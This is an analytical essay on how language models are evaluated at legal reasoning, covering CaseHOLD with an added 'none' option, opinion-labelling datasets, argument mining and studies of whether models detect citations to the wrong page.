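Court opinions are public, and models have probably been trained on many of them, so a model might fill the blank from memory. To test this, Arvin had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each excerpt with invented case names and citations but the same legal reasoning. For example, "In re Allstate" became "In re Nationwide", with a different volume, page and court. GPT-4o's score fell only slightly, from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

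GPT-4o evidently doesn't need the case name for most questions. But the rewriting changed only about a tenth of a typical excerpt, and in the *Allstate* example it left the quotations and statute numbers unchanged, so a model that had seen the opinion in training might still recognise it. Arvin accepts that the experiment is not conclusive.

Scores have risen since then. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 88.2% of the test set right. Two months earlier, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. Its main results combine CaseHOLD and SCALR with ten other legal reasoning tests, including bar exam questions. Large models averaged between 66.5% and 77.8% on these tests, and the company's own large model averaged 73.2%. We can't tell from these averages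 how well any of the models identifies holdings. Chen and colleagues also warn that public tests become less useful over time, because the answers can end up in training data and the best models' scores end up close together near the top.

### Taking the right answer away

A lawyer may search for a case to support a point and find only cases that don't. The useful response from a model is then to say that none fits, which is called abstention. Standard CaseHOLD cannot test abstention because one of its five candidate holdings is always correct.

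Demir added a sixth option to every question, stating that none of the listed holdings is the one the case is cited for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none" the right answer. He chose the replacements the same way CaseHOLD's wrong options were chosen, using a word-similarity score that gives extra weight to rare words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replacements' average similarity to the correct holding was 0.28, about the same as the 0.30 for CaseHOLD's wrong options. He excluded any holding that scored above 0.75, which would be close to a copy.

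One altered question concerns *In re Bernal*, a federal appeals case from 2000. The citing court had written that it should not introduce a remedy that only looks fairer in hindsight. All five holdings mention remedies. The replacement compares a claim that someone raised too late with a remedy that someone pursued too late, and all six generative models in the study chose it. (Generative models are the ordinary kind, which answer in text.)

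Demir also tested four decision models. These are also built from language models, but they give a probability for each option instead of producing text. The first, Jev, came out in September 2026. The table shows the results for all ten models.

| Model | Correct on standard CaseHOLD | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
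| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 (decision model) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision model) | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |

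The generative models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions where no listed holding was right. Each abstained on less than 8% of the questions that had a right answer (last column). Jev picked a wrong holding least often, but it abstained on about a quarter of the questions that had a right answer.

A good score on the standard test does not guarantee that a model will avoid picking a wrong holding when the right one is missing. Gemini and pplx-decider both score 88%, but pplx-decider picks a wrong holding in 56.5% of such cases and Gemini in 37.8%. A model's stated confidence doesn't give much warning of these errors either. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir had GPT-6 Luna rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Its average rating was 91 when it picked a holding and none was right.

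These figures don't show the limit of what current models can do. The generative models were mostly small and cheap. Demir ran them on the lowest reasoning setting above none (GPT-4o-mini has no such setting) and made them reply with only an option's letter. A larger model with time to work through the passage might abstain more often, but Demir cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 study covering twenty datasets, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

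Some of the answers counted as mistakes may also be reasonable. Two judges can state the same rule in different words, so a replacement holding from another case could fit the passage well. Demir reports no manual check of the altered questions and no human score on them. A lawyer who saw only the *Bernal* excerpt and the five holdings might have chosen the same one as the models. Still, flawed questions can't explain why GPT-4o-mini picked a holding more than twice as often as Gemini, since both models answered the same questions.

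### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing never scores worse than leaving a blank. A model that is 30% sure of its best answer, for example, earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by leaving a blank. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025, as Demir reports, that models keep making things up partly because developers train and grade them this way.

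Adding a "none" option helps only in part. In Demir's version, "none" is correct for 31% of the questions, so a model that never chose it could still score up to 69%. Overall accuracy on this version was 73.1% for pplx-decider and 63.9% for Jev, but the rates in the table imply that pplx-decider named a wrong holding more often, about 1,360 times compared with about 960 for Jev, including on questions where the right one was listed. Jev's accuracy was lower because it answered "none" to about 950 questions where the right holding was listed, while pplx-decider did so about 70 times.

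A lawyer who gets a needless "none" has to look something up, but a wrong holding may end up in a brief. On these figures, Jev becomes the better choice once a wrong holding is a little more than twice as bad as a needless search. Demir knows of no study that measures the real ratio, which surely varies. A large firm may have someone to check every citation, but a person without a lawyer may not notice a wrong holding.

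Users of a decision model can also choose how cautious it is by setting the probability of "none" at which they stop trusting its answer. Given one question with a right holding and one without, the four models assign "none" a higher probability on the second 73% to 89% of the time. But an ordinary model can do as well or better. When Demir adjusted pplx-decider to reject questions with a right holding as rarely as Gemini did, it identified 57.7% of the questions without one, compared with 62.2% for Gemini.

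### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Demir then combined the two models so that the user accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gives the same one, and a person reviews the rest. On 3,720 questions, the share with a wrong holding fell from 18.4% for Gemini alone to 9.4%. The second model added about 1% to the cost.

More questions now go to a person. The share of questions that someone has to review even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share of correct results barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%, but Demir counts a question as correct if the models disagree and none of the listed holdings was right. A person would have to review those questions too, so the total share needing review is higher than 12.7%.

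The method works because the two models often make different mistakes. It can't catch the mistakes they share, so nearly one question in ten still ended with a wrong holding. Demir also looked for the best arrangement if a wrong holding is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review. For most pairs of models, that arrangement sent more than half of all questions to a person and let through wrong holdings in about 2% of cases or fewer.

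### What the citation alone gives away

Demir repeated Arvin's test with invented names on 406 standard questions and added two variations. In one, he removed the citation of the case in question but kept the rest of the excerpt. In the other, he removed the excerpt and showed only the citation and the five candidates.

Using invented names lowered the ten models' accuracy by 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, and removing the citation lowered it by 0.5 to 5.2 points. But when given only the citation, Gemini still chose the right holding 74.4% of the time and pplx-decider 71.2%. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right 50.0% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 34.7%, compared with 20% for guessing.

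Gemini can therefore reach most of the answers without being given the opinion, either by recalling something about the cited case or by inferring which candidate fits the surrounding text. What it recalls may come from the opinion itself or from other courts' descriptions of it, since judges often describe a well-known case in much the same words.

A third way to find the right answer may be to pick the candidate most like the others, because CaseHOLD's wrong options all resemble the right one but need not resemble each other. Showing models only the five candidates would be an easy way to check this, but neither Arvin nor Demir reports such a test.

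A model can also do fairly well on CaseHOLD without being able to state a holding. Demir trained a small legal model, released with the dataset in 2021, on 42,509 of the questions. The model sorts text into categories and cannot write a sentence, but it got 75.7% of the test set right, about the same as Claude Haiku 5.5.

### The missing opinion

On CaseHOLD, the right answer is whatever the citing court wrote about the earlier case. Suppose a later Westmark judge, in a dispute about a signed waiver, cites *Harlow* with the parenthetical "holding that a customer who signs a waiver has no claim". *Harlow* did not hold that, because its sentence about waivers was dictum. CaseHOLD would still treat the parenthetical as the correct answer. A model that correctly rejected it would lose a point, and Demir's version would count its answer as a false abstention.

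Judges have good reasons to describe precedents accurately, so most of the answers are probably sound. But the descriptions of CaseHOLD and SCALR don't mention anyone checking the parentheticals against the cited opinions, so the error rate is unknown. Unlike CaseHOLD, SCALR has some protection against parentheticals that report a remark on a side issue, because such a remark is unlikely to answer the question the Supreme Court had agreed to decide.

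The citing court also chooses how broadly to state the holding. One judge might describe *Donoghue v Stevenson* as a decision about sealed drinks and another as one about manufactured goods. In a CaseHOLD question based on either judge's opinion, that judge's description would be the only correct answer. But models rarely have to choose between the two descriptions, because the wrong options come from other cases.

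The Coast Guard question casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' claim that using real holdings from other cases as the wrong options prevents anyone from solving CaseHOLD by matching surface patterns. A real holding about prisons is easy to rule out when the passage concerns ships. Similar wording makes the choice harder, but a model can often succeed by choosing the candidate closest in subject to the sentence before the blank.

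A high score shows that the model can usually follow a legal argument well enough to tell which rule the writer needs at that point, which would help a lawyer sort through search results. The score is weaker evidence that the model knows what the cited case established.

For that, the wrong options would have to come from the same case. A question about *Harlow* could list the ruling on unseen notices, the sentence about waivers, the dissenting judge's view of notices in plain sight, the concurring judge's view that no wording can protect a careless kennel, and a rule that kennels must pay for every injury. All five are about kennels and liability, so a model would need more than the topic to choose among them. It would need the opinion's text, as it does when checking a claim against a cited page, or an accurate memory of the case, as it does when stating a holding without a list.

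## Finding the deciding reasons inside an opinion

CaseHOLD does not include the cited opinion in what it gives a model, whereas lawyers usually have the opinion and must work out from it what decided the case. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, call this task particularly difficult for AI because courts do not label their binding rules. They add that a *ratio decidendi* is an abstract legal concept, "not an explicit piece of text".

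Even in a short case like *Harlow*, a reader needs several passages to identify the holding. One sentence in the middle of the opinion might state it, but the reader can tell that this sentence is the holding only by comparing it with the facts near the start and the result on the last page.

In most tests in this area, the model labels passages by their function, which is a simpler task than finding the deciding reasons. In others, it predicts the result from the court's reasons, checks a summary or reconstructs the argument.

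### Labelling passages by function

LegalBench, a large collection of legal tests that Neel Guha and colleagues released in 2023, includes a task in which a model sorts paragraphs from court decisions into categories such as facts, issue, rule and analysis. In the main results that Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, GPT-5.4 averages 82.3% over the whole collection, Claude Opus 4.8 averages 81.8%, and Gemma 4 31B, which they class as a small model, averages 83.1%. These averages differ little between large and small models, and they cover many different skills, so they are weak evidence of how well a model sorts paragraphs. Even a perfect score on the sorting task would not show that a model can identify a holding, since a paragraph of analysis can contain a holding, a dictum or both.

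In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) tested models on 4,042 hand-labelled sentences from Texas criminal cases, then used Llama 3 70B to label 2.9 million sentences from US Supreme Court decisions. The six labels are fact, issue, "rule/law/holding", analysis, conclusion and other.

The third label, "rule/law/holding", covers any sentence that states or refers to a rule, a statute or a holding, so it is broader than what a lawyer is looking for. Under one set of instructions, the models are to put "holdings from precedent" under this label and the court's own holding under "conclusion". In *Harlow*, the waiver sentence is dictum, but it would probably get the "rule/law/holding" label because it states a rule. The ruling on unseen notices would probably get the "conclusion" label.

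Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, labelled 65.4% of the Texas sentences correctly when given only the definitions. Asking it to justify each label raised this to 75.9%, and training it on 2,585 labelled sentences raised it to 85.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.41% with each of the three prompt styles, well below the 17% expected from random guessing. Wang and colleagues partly blame parsing issues, and the three identical scores suggest that their software failed to read the model's answers. That leaves no usable result for a large commercial model.

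The labels used as the answer key also contain errors. Students labelled the Texas sentences, GPT-4 flagged 1,058 of the labels as doubtful, and reviewers agreed that 273 were wrong. After further checks, Wang and colleagues estimated that 785 labels, or 19.4%, had been wrong. But 785 is also the number of flagged labels that the reviewers cleared (1,058 − 273), so the estimate may be a mistake. The 273 confirmed errors are about 7% of all the labels. The "rule/law/holding" and "analysis" labels were especially likely to be wrong.

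For *AnnoCaseLaw*, Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues (2025) had three final-year law students at Oxford spend several months marking up the full opinions in 471 negligence cases from Arkansas, Illinois and New Mexico. The students highlighted the facts, procedural history, relevant precedents, application of law to the facts, and outcome. An average opinion runs to about 3,800 words, and the passages applying law to facts make up less than 7% of it. The scheme has no label for dicta, although the students could leave a stray remark unhighlighted.

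Models did only moderately well at copying out the same passages. They improved when Sesodia and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro five worked examples or fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 50 cases. The largest gains were on outcomes, which courts tend to announce in stock phrases. Models also got better at finding passages that apply law to facts, which are scattered through an opinion and have no standard wording.

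### Recognising types of argument

A model may find a court's reasoning without being able to tell what each part does. *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (Habernal, Faber and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset of 373 European Court of Human Rights decisions in which legal experts marked 15 types of argument, such as applying the law to the case, relying on the court's own precedents, or weighing whether a state's interference with a right was proportionate.

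In *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments*, Held and Habernal (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on this dataset and compared it with a far smaller model trained on legal text. They scored both models with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses passages or marks the wrong ones. Both models scored 0.97 at telling argument from other text. When the models also had to name the type of argument, Llama averaged 0.30 across the types and the smaller model averaged 0.41.

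This average gives every type of argument the same weight, however rare. More than a quarter of the gap comes from arguments based on comparative law, and the test set contains only two of those. If common types count for more, both models score 0.73, and Llama is slightly better on the two most common types. But Llama does seem weaker on some rarer types. On the 16 passages in which the court distinguished a precedent, it scored 0.12 and the small model scored 0.43.

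Held and Habernal expected the models to improve if they could see more of the judgment. Adding the four preceding paragraphs made little difference, and adding the whole judgment, along with the experts' guidelines, cut Llama's average to 0.20. The output format may explain some of this drop. The model had to copy out the text with tags inserted, and a single altered word made a paragraph invalid. With whole judgments, only about 60% of the outputs had the right format. The result therefore doesn't establish that models read a passage less well in context, which would be worrying because a lawyer needs the whole opinion to identify a holding. The Llama models also date from 2024, and Held and Habernal think much larger models might do better.

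### From the court's reasons to the result

Someone who follows a court's reasons should usually be able to work out who won. Sesodia and colleagues gave models parts of 394 opinions from their dataset and asked whether the court had affirmed the lower court's decision, reversed it, or affirmed part and reversed part. The table shows F1 scores, weighted by how common each outcome was.

| What the model saw | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Random guessing |
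|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and procedural history | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| The same, with precedents added | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The same, with application of law to facts also added | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The precedents didn't help. When Sesodia and colleagues asked two of the models to summarise cited cases from their citations alone, the models could rarely add anything to the citation, so a list of cases may have given them little usable information. The court's own reasoning helped a lot, but the models still made many mistakes. Sesodia and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer the outcome from statements of legal reasoning.

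Other explanations are possible. The highlighted passages may leave out a ruling on a second issue, which would matter when the outcome was mixed. A lawyer with the same extracts might also get some cases wrong, and the study has no human score for comparison. All three models date from early 2025 or before. Even a better score would not show that a model had found the holding, because it could correctly predict that Harlow wins without identifying whether the reason was the unseen notice or something else.

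In an earlier experiment, *What About the Precedent*, Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) used outcome prediction to compare two theories of precedent. One was Goodhart's, which they took to be that a precedent's facts matter most. The other was the English judge Lord Halsbury's view that its arguments matter most. They used 9,585 cases from the European Court of Human Rights that cite earlier cases in the same collection. Their models predicted which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. One model saw only the facts of the new case. Another also saw the facts and outcomes of the cited cases, and a third saw the arguments and outcomes of the cited cases.

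Valvoda and colleagues measured how uncertain each model remained about the outcome, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With the new case's facts alone, the uncertainty was 2.99 nats. The precedents' facts reduced it by 0.18 nats (6%), to 2.81, while their arguments reduced it by 0.31 nats (10%), to 2.68. The abstract gives 0.38 for the arguments, which does not match these figures. Valvoda and colleagues concluded that Halsbury's view was more accurate for this court. The facts helped more for six of the Convention's core articles, but there were too few cases per article to test whether those reversals were significant.

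This was a weak test of Goodhart's theory. A reader often needs the judge's reasoning to tell which facts were material, but the experiment used whatever text came under the heading "The Facts". It also cut the text from cited cases to 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so important facts might be left out of a long account. And even if arguments predict outcomes better, it doesn't follow that they are what binds later courts.

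### Summaries that leave out the reasons

A case summary can give the right result but omit the reasons for it. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) has 1,414 yes/no items based on Korean court decisions, and some of the items ask whether a summary of a decision is acceptable. To make unacceptable summaries, the researchers added invented content to some and removed something legally essential from others. Three Korean attorneys checked the answers.

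GPT-5.4, a predecessor of the GPT-6 models, did best overall of the 13 models. Across all tasks, its F1 score was 0.933 on items about invented content but only 0.533 on items about omissions. Its balanced accuracy on omissions, which is the average of its accuracy on items where "yes" was correct and on items where "no" was correct, was 58%. Always answering "yes" would score 50%. On summaries alone, the 13 models averaged 86% for invented content and 60% for omissions. Always giving the more common answer on those omission items would score 58%.

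One item concerns a 2002 decision of the Supreme Court of Korea, which found a mortgage contract void because the plaintiff had lacked the mental capacity to make it. The incomplete summary correctly reports that the contract was void for lack of capacity, but it leaves out the evidence for that finding and the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's contrary view. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, accepted the summary. A lawyer who relied on it would know the result but would find it hard to judge whether a new client's situation was similar enough for the decision to apply.

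The test's design may partly explain the models' errors. The sample questions in the *TriBench-Ko* paper ask whether a summary is accurate. If the omission items use the same wording, "yes" is a reasonable answer for a summary that is incomplete but contains nothing false. The models also had at most 64 tokens for their answers, which left little room to work through a decision in writing. A fairer test might state what a complete summary must contain, or ask the model to list what is missing.

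### Reconstructing the argument

Burgess, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Using Generative AI to Identify Arguments in Judges' Reasons*, set a task closer to what lawyers do. They gave models five recent decisions of the High Court of Australia and asked for the chain of argument that led to each result. Each step had to follow a simple logical form: if A, then B; A is true; therefore B. For *Harlow*, a good answer might be:

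1. If a customer has not seen a notice, she has not agreed to it. Harlow had not seen the notice, so she had not agreed to it.
2. If a customer has not agreed to a notice, it does not protect a careless kennel. Harlow had not agreed to the notice, so it did not protect the kennel.

The waiver sentence is not part of this chain. It could supply the rule "if a customer signs a waiver, she has no claim", but Harlow signed no waiver, so the rule does not apply. Someone who reconstructs the argument correctly has therefore separated the holding from this dictum without using either word. The method resembles Abramowicz and Stearns's idea of following the court's path to its judgment.

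Two academics used a rubric and a sample answer to mark the models' answers, without knowing which model had written them. Claude 3.5 averaged up to 90%, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o averaged no more than 50%. Burgess and colleagues warn that even poor answers can look well stated to a layperson. Five cases are too few to rank models reliably, and another lawyer might divide the same argument into different steps. But in 2024 one model could recover most of the argument in some judgments from a single prompt of the kind a law student might write.

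### What a direct test would need

None of these datasets labels statements as holding or dictum, but Linna and Linna describe a measure called *ratio decidendi* identification accuracy. It records whether the rule a model extracts from an opinion matches the one legal experts recognise as the core holding. They cite a 2025 article by Buckley and colleagues, who developed a way to prompt models to extract *rationes* from judgments. Linna and Linna report no scores, and their measure, which assumes one core holding, would need adjusting for cases with several.

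A direct test could give the model a full opinion, including any concurrences and dissents, and ask whether one statement in it is holding, dictum, or neither. "Neither" would cover statements from a dissent or from the court's account of a party's argument. At least two lawyers would independently label each statement and point to the passages that support their labels.

Later opinions could supply some labels with little work, because judges sometimes describe a statement in an earlier case as dictum. CaseHOLD uses judges' parentheticals in a similar way. But judges have most reason to discuss a statement's status when the parties disagree about it, or when they would prefer not to follow it. A test built only from such remarks would contain too many hard cases, and lawyers would still have to check the labels against the earlier opinions.

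The most informative items would keep a statement the same and change the case around it. "A customer who signs a waiver has no claim" is dictum if Harlow signed nothing, but it is the holding if she signed a waiver and lost for that reason. To get both versions right, a model has to compare the sentence with the facts and the result. A model that uses only the sentence cannot be expected to score above 50% on such pairs.

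## Checking whether a cited page supports a claim

A lawyer who checks the citations in a brief has a narrower job than someone looking for a holding. She opens each case at the cited page to see whether the text there supports the brief's sentence. Suppose a brief cites page 311 of *Harlow* for the rule about unseen notices, but that page only describes how the dog got out. The citation fails, even though the rule appears three pages later in the same opinion.

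Two studies tested language models on this kind of task and got very different results. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) reported that models missed roughly 40% to 60% of wrong page numbers in court opinions. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) reported that the best model gave the right answer for 97% of claims. Both studies gave the models the cited text. Checkers that must find the case themselves are also weakest on wrong pinpoint citations and misstated content, according to Verma's account of *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026).

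### Real citations with one thing changed

Verma started with citations from US federal court opinions and from briefs, and kept those that offer a case as direct support for a legal claim. GPT-4.1-mini did the sorting, and its labels were right 83% of the time on a sample that legal analysts had labelled. Verma treated these original citations as good, then made bad ones by changing them in one of three ways:

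- **Unrelated case:** a case from an entirely different document replaces the cited one.
- **Case from the same document:** another case that the writer cited a few paragraphs earlier replaces it.
- **Wrong page:** the case stays the same and only the pinpoint changes.

Verma could replace a cited case with another from the same document only in opinions, because the briefs came without their earlier paragraphs. Verma also tried a few dozen substitutions involving cases that another opinion distinguishes or criticises.

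Each model received the paragraph, with the citation marked, and the cited text. The cited text was only the pinpoint page or range of pages if the citation had a pinpoint, and the whole case otherwise. The model had to classify the citation as "on point" or not, meaning whether the cited text supports the claim, and give a reason.

A wrong page is hard to spot because everything else about the citation is right. The case concerns the same parties and often the same legal rule as the paragraph. In the five examples Verma prints, the wrong page is only three to seven pages from the correct one.

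### What the models caught

Verma tested thirteen models, one of them at two reasoning settings, for a total of fourteen configurations. They flagged 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the cases from the same document, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. The table shows eight of the fourteen configurations.

| Model | Same-document case caught (opinions) | Wrong page caught (opinions) | Good citations flagged (opinions) | Wrong page caught (briefs) | Good citations flagged (briefs) |
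|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.2% | 59.2% | 11.9% | 74.8% | 12.0% |
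| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in opinions, but it also flagged more than a third of the good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest and raised the fewest false alarms. Verma takes Opus's low recall as a sign that more capable models do not reliably do better, since Opus is nominally stronger than Sonnet, but the ranking partly reflects how readily each model flags citations by default. When Verma gave Opus a stricter prompt, it caught 51.5% of the wrong pages and flagged 5.1% of the good citations, beating Sonnet's result in the table on both counts.

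GPT-5.4 was the only model the study tested both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its recall on wrong pages by 11 points for opinions and 18 for briefs, and slightly lowered its false positive rate. It still missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions and 18% in briefs. Companies have since released stronger models than any in the study, so these figures don't show the best that current models can do.

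Every model caught more wrong pages in briefs than in opinions. Verma suggests that briefs may state narrower claims, which would make a wrong page easier to spot, but does not test this. Only 145 of the case citations from briefs had a pinpoint, so differences of a few points between models on briefs could easily be due to chance.

### Right subject, wrong text

One of the model's rare failures to reject an unrelated case involved a paragraph about the courts' power to review congressional districts. The paragraph quoted *Wesberry v. Sanders*, but Verma's program had replaced that citation with *Bartlett v. Strickland*, a decision about the Voting Rights Act. The model accepted the citation even though the quoted words are not in *Bartlett*. Both cases concern how states draw electoral districts.

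Verma then studied the wrong pages that GPT-5 had accepted, and concluded that it often treated a page on the same subject as support for the claim. For example, a paragraph citing *United States v. Seckinger* relied on the rule that courts read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it. The substituted pages came from the dissent, which according to Verma discusses a contract clause but does not state the rule, yet GPT-5 wrote that the passage reflected the rule. Even if the dissent had stated it, the dissent would have been poor evidence of what the court held, and a model that sees only two pages may be unable to tell that they come from a dissent.

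In about two-thirds of the misses, GPT-5 wrote in its explanation that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that Verma did not find there. This invented support could do more harm than a bare "yes", because a lawyer who reads it may see no reason to open the page.

Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation. When GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were not on the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught most of those cases.

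### The Trump casino case

Verma's main illustration of invented support is doubtful. It comes from *In Re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, a 1993 federal appeals decision. Investors who had bought bonds to finance the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City sued because the prospectus expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to repay them. The prospectus had accompanied that statement with detailed warnings, so the court rejected the claim under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which holds that specific warnings can make an optimistic statement too unimportant to sue over.

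The test paragraph describes the doctrine as reflecting the "unremarkable proposition that statements must be analyzed in context" and cites page 371, which Verma's program substituted for the correct page, 364. The text Verma gives for page 371 is about competition between casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the case explicitly requires a court to consider an alleged misrepresentation "within the context in which it was communicated". Verma reports that this text does not appear on page 371.

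In a copy of the opinion that marks the original page breaks, however, Judge Becker writes on page 371 that the court must consider an alleged misrepresentation "within the context in which the speaker communicated it", which differs from GPT-5's version only in the last few words. He then explains the bespeaks caution doctrine on the same page, while the passage about competition is on page 370. Page 371 therefore reasonably supports the claim, and the answer key's rejection of it looks wrong.

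How GPT-5 produced the quotation depends on the extract it received, because Verma's software may have cut the page in the wrong place. If the extract continued from the competition passage into page 371, GPT-5 probably read the sentence there and misquoted it slightly. If the extract stopped earlier, GPT-5 must have recalled the sentence from training or come very close by luck. Either would be a serious fault in a checker, because it would have quoted words that were not in the extract, though they would still be almost exactly the court's.

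GPT-5 may also have relied on memory in another of the printed misses. A paragraph quotes a line about the courts' duty to harmonise a jury's answers, and Verma's program changed the cited page from 1464 to 1467. GPT-5 wrote that the text "expressly holds" that the court must adopt a consistent view. In *Technical Resource Services, Inc. v. Dornier Medical Systems, Inc.*, Anderson (1998) quotes an earlier case right beside that line for the rule that a court "must adopt that view" if it makes the answers consistent. GPT-5 may have remembered the correct page while looking at a different one, or it may have guessed, since the paragraph gives a good idea of the rule.

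### How many of the labels are wrong?

The casino example also makes the 92% figure hard to interpret. The test paragraph takes its quotation from a later case, *Rubinstein v. Collins*, which cites the casino decision. On page 364, the correct page, Becker puts the same idea differently, calling the doctrine "essentially shorthand" for the principle that courts consider statements in context. A search for the quoted words would therefore reject the correct page as well as the wrong one. Scanning errors can also make a search miss the correct page. The online copy with page breaks has "easino/ho-tel" where the judge wrote "casino/hotel". Verma does not report how often quoted words are missing from the correct pages, which readers would need to know to interpret the 92%.

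In the other 8% of those misses, the quoted words do appear on the supposedly wrong page, so GPT-5 may have been right to accept that page. Judges also tend to repeat their main points. Becker, for example, states the principle about context on pages 364, 369 and 371, so a citation to any of the three would be defensible.

Verma acknowledges that some changed citations may still be on point by chance. To check the labels, three legal analysts each judged 23 citations from each dataset. On average they agreed with the answer key 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, though one analyst agreed only 70% of the time for briefs. The samples mixed good and bad citations, and the analysts had the whole cited case, whereas the models saw one page. All three analysts judged the same ten citations from briefs. Verma classes seven of these as swaps with a case from the same document, a type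 that the briefs supposedly could not provide. The check therefore gives little information about wrong pages, especially in briefs.

Still, errors in the key probably don't explain most of the misses. Suppose 12 of every 100 changed pages in opinions actually support the claim, and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning correctly accepted all 12. It flagged about 60 of the 100, so it would have missed about 28 of the 88 real errors, or nearly a third. Errors in the key could explain all its misses only if about 40 of the 100 labels were wrong.

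### The cost of a stricter prompt

Verma's original prompt asked whether the cited content "explicitly or implicitly supports" the claim. It did not warn the model that a page from the right case can still fail to support it. The stricter version added these instructions:

- If the paragraph quotes specific words, check that they appear in the cited text, and reject the citation if they don't.
- Judge the page supplied, not the case in general.
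- Do not accept a citation just because the page discusses the same area of law.
- Do not claim that the page "expressly states" something unless those words, or a close paraphrase, are there.

It also included an example of a wrong page, which Verma adapted from the *Dornier* item in the test. Recall on wrong pages rose for every model, by 10 to 28 points for opinions and 7 to 36 points for briefs. False positive rates also rose, by 1 to 25 points.

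The next table applies the rates for court opinions to an imaginary batch of 1,000 citations in which 20 have the wrong page.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, original prompt | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | False alarms, original prompt | False alarms, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 12 | 15 | 128 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 16 | 117 | 357 |
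| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 14 | 108 | 134 |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made models more sceptical overall, not more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false positive rate tripled, but it fits Opus poorly, because its recall on opinions rose 15 points and its false positive rate only 1. Recall on opinions rose by more points than the false positive rate in thirteen of the fourteen configurations, so most models became at least somewhat better at telling bad citations from good ones. But because most citations are good, the stricter prompt can still create a lot of work. In the imaginary batch, GPT-5.4 finds about three more wrong pages but raises 63 more false alarms.

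The instruction about quotations may cause some of these false alarms. A model that followed it would have to reject page 364 in the casino case, since the quoted words are not in the main text of that page. But the prompt did more than make models search for quotations, since GPT-5's recall rose by 10.5 points even on examples without a quotation, compared with 14.1 points on examples with one.

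### Short claims against a whole opinion

Demir, who added the "none" option to CaseHOLD, worked with Canbaz on a different kind of test, called PARCEL. It gives the model a complete opinion and one short claim about it, written in the style of an explanatory parenthetical. The model must label the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not found". "Not found" is for claims the opinion neither supports nor contradicts.

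Demir and Canbaz used 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025 by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. A language model, given parentheticals from real briefs as examples, wrote 849 supported claims about the court's rules, reasons, facts and treatment of other cases. It then distorted them to produce twice as many refuted claims and an equal number of not-found claims, for a total of 3,396. With *Harlow* as the opinion, the four ways of making a refuted claim might look like this:

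- **Swapped name:** the carelessness was the trial judge's, not the worker's.
- **Reversed outcome:** the supreme court affirmed the ruling for the kennel.
- **Changed condition:** a notice fails to protect a careless kennel whether or not the customer has seen it.
- **Majority and dissent swapped:** the court held that a notice in plain view binds every customer.

The remaining three produce claims for which the right answer is "not found":

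- **Phantom citation:** the court distinguished an earlier case that the opinion never mentions.
- **Unaddressed argument:** the court declined to consider whether Harlow had trained her dog badly.
- **Missing detail:** Harlow filed her appeal in March.

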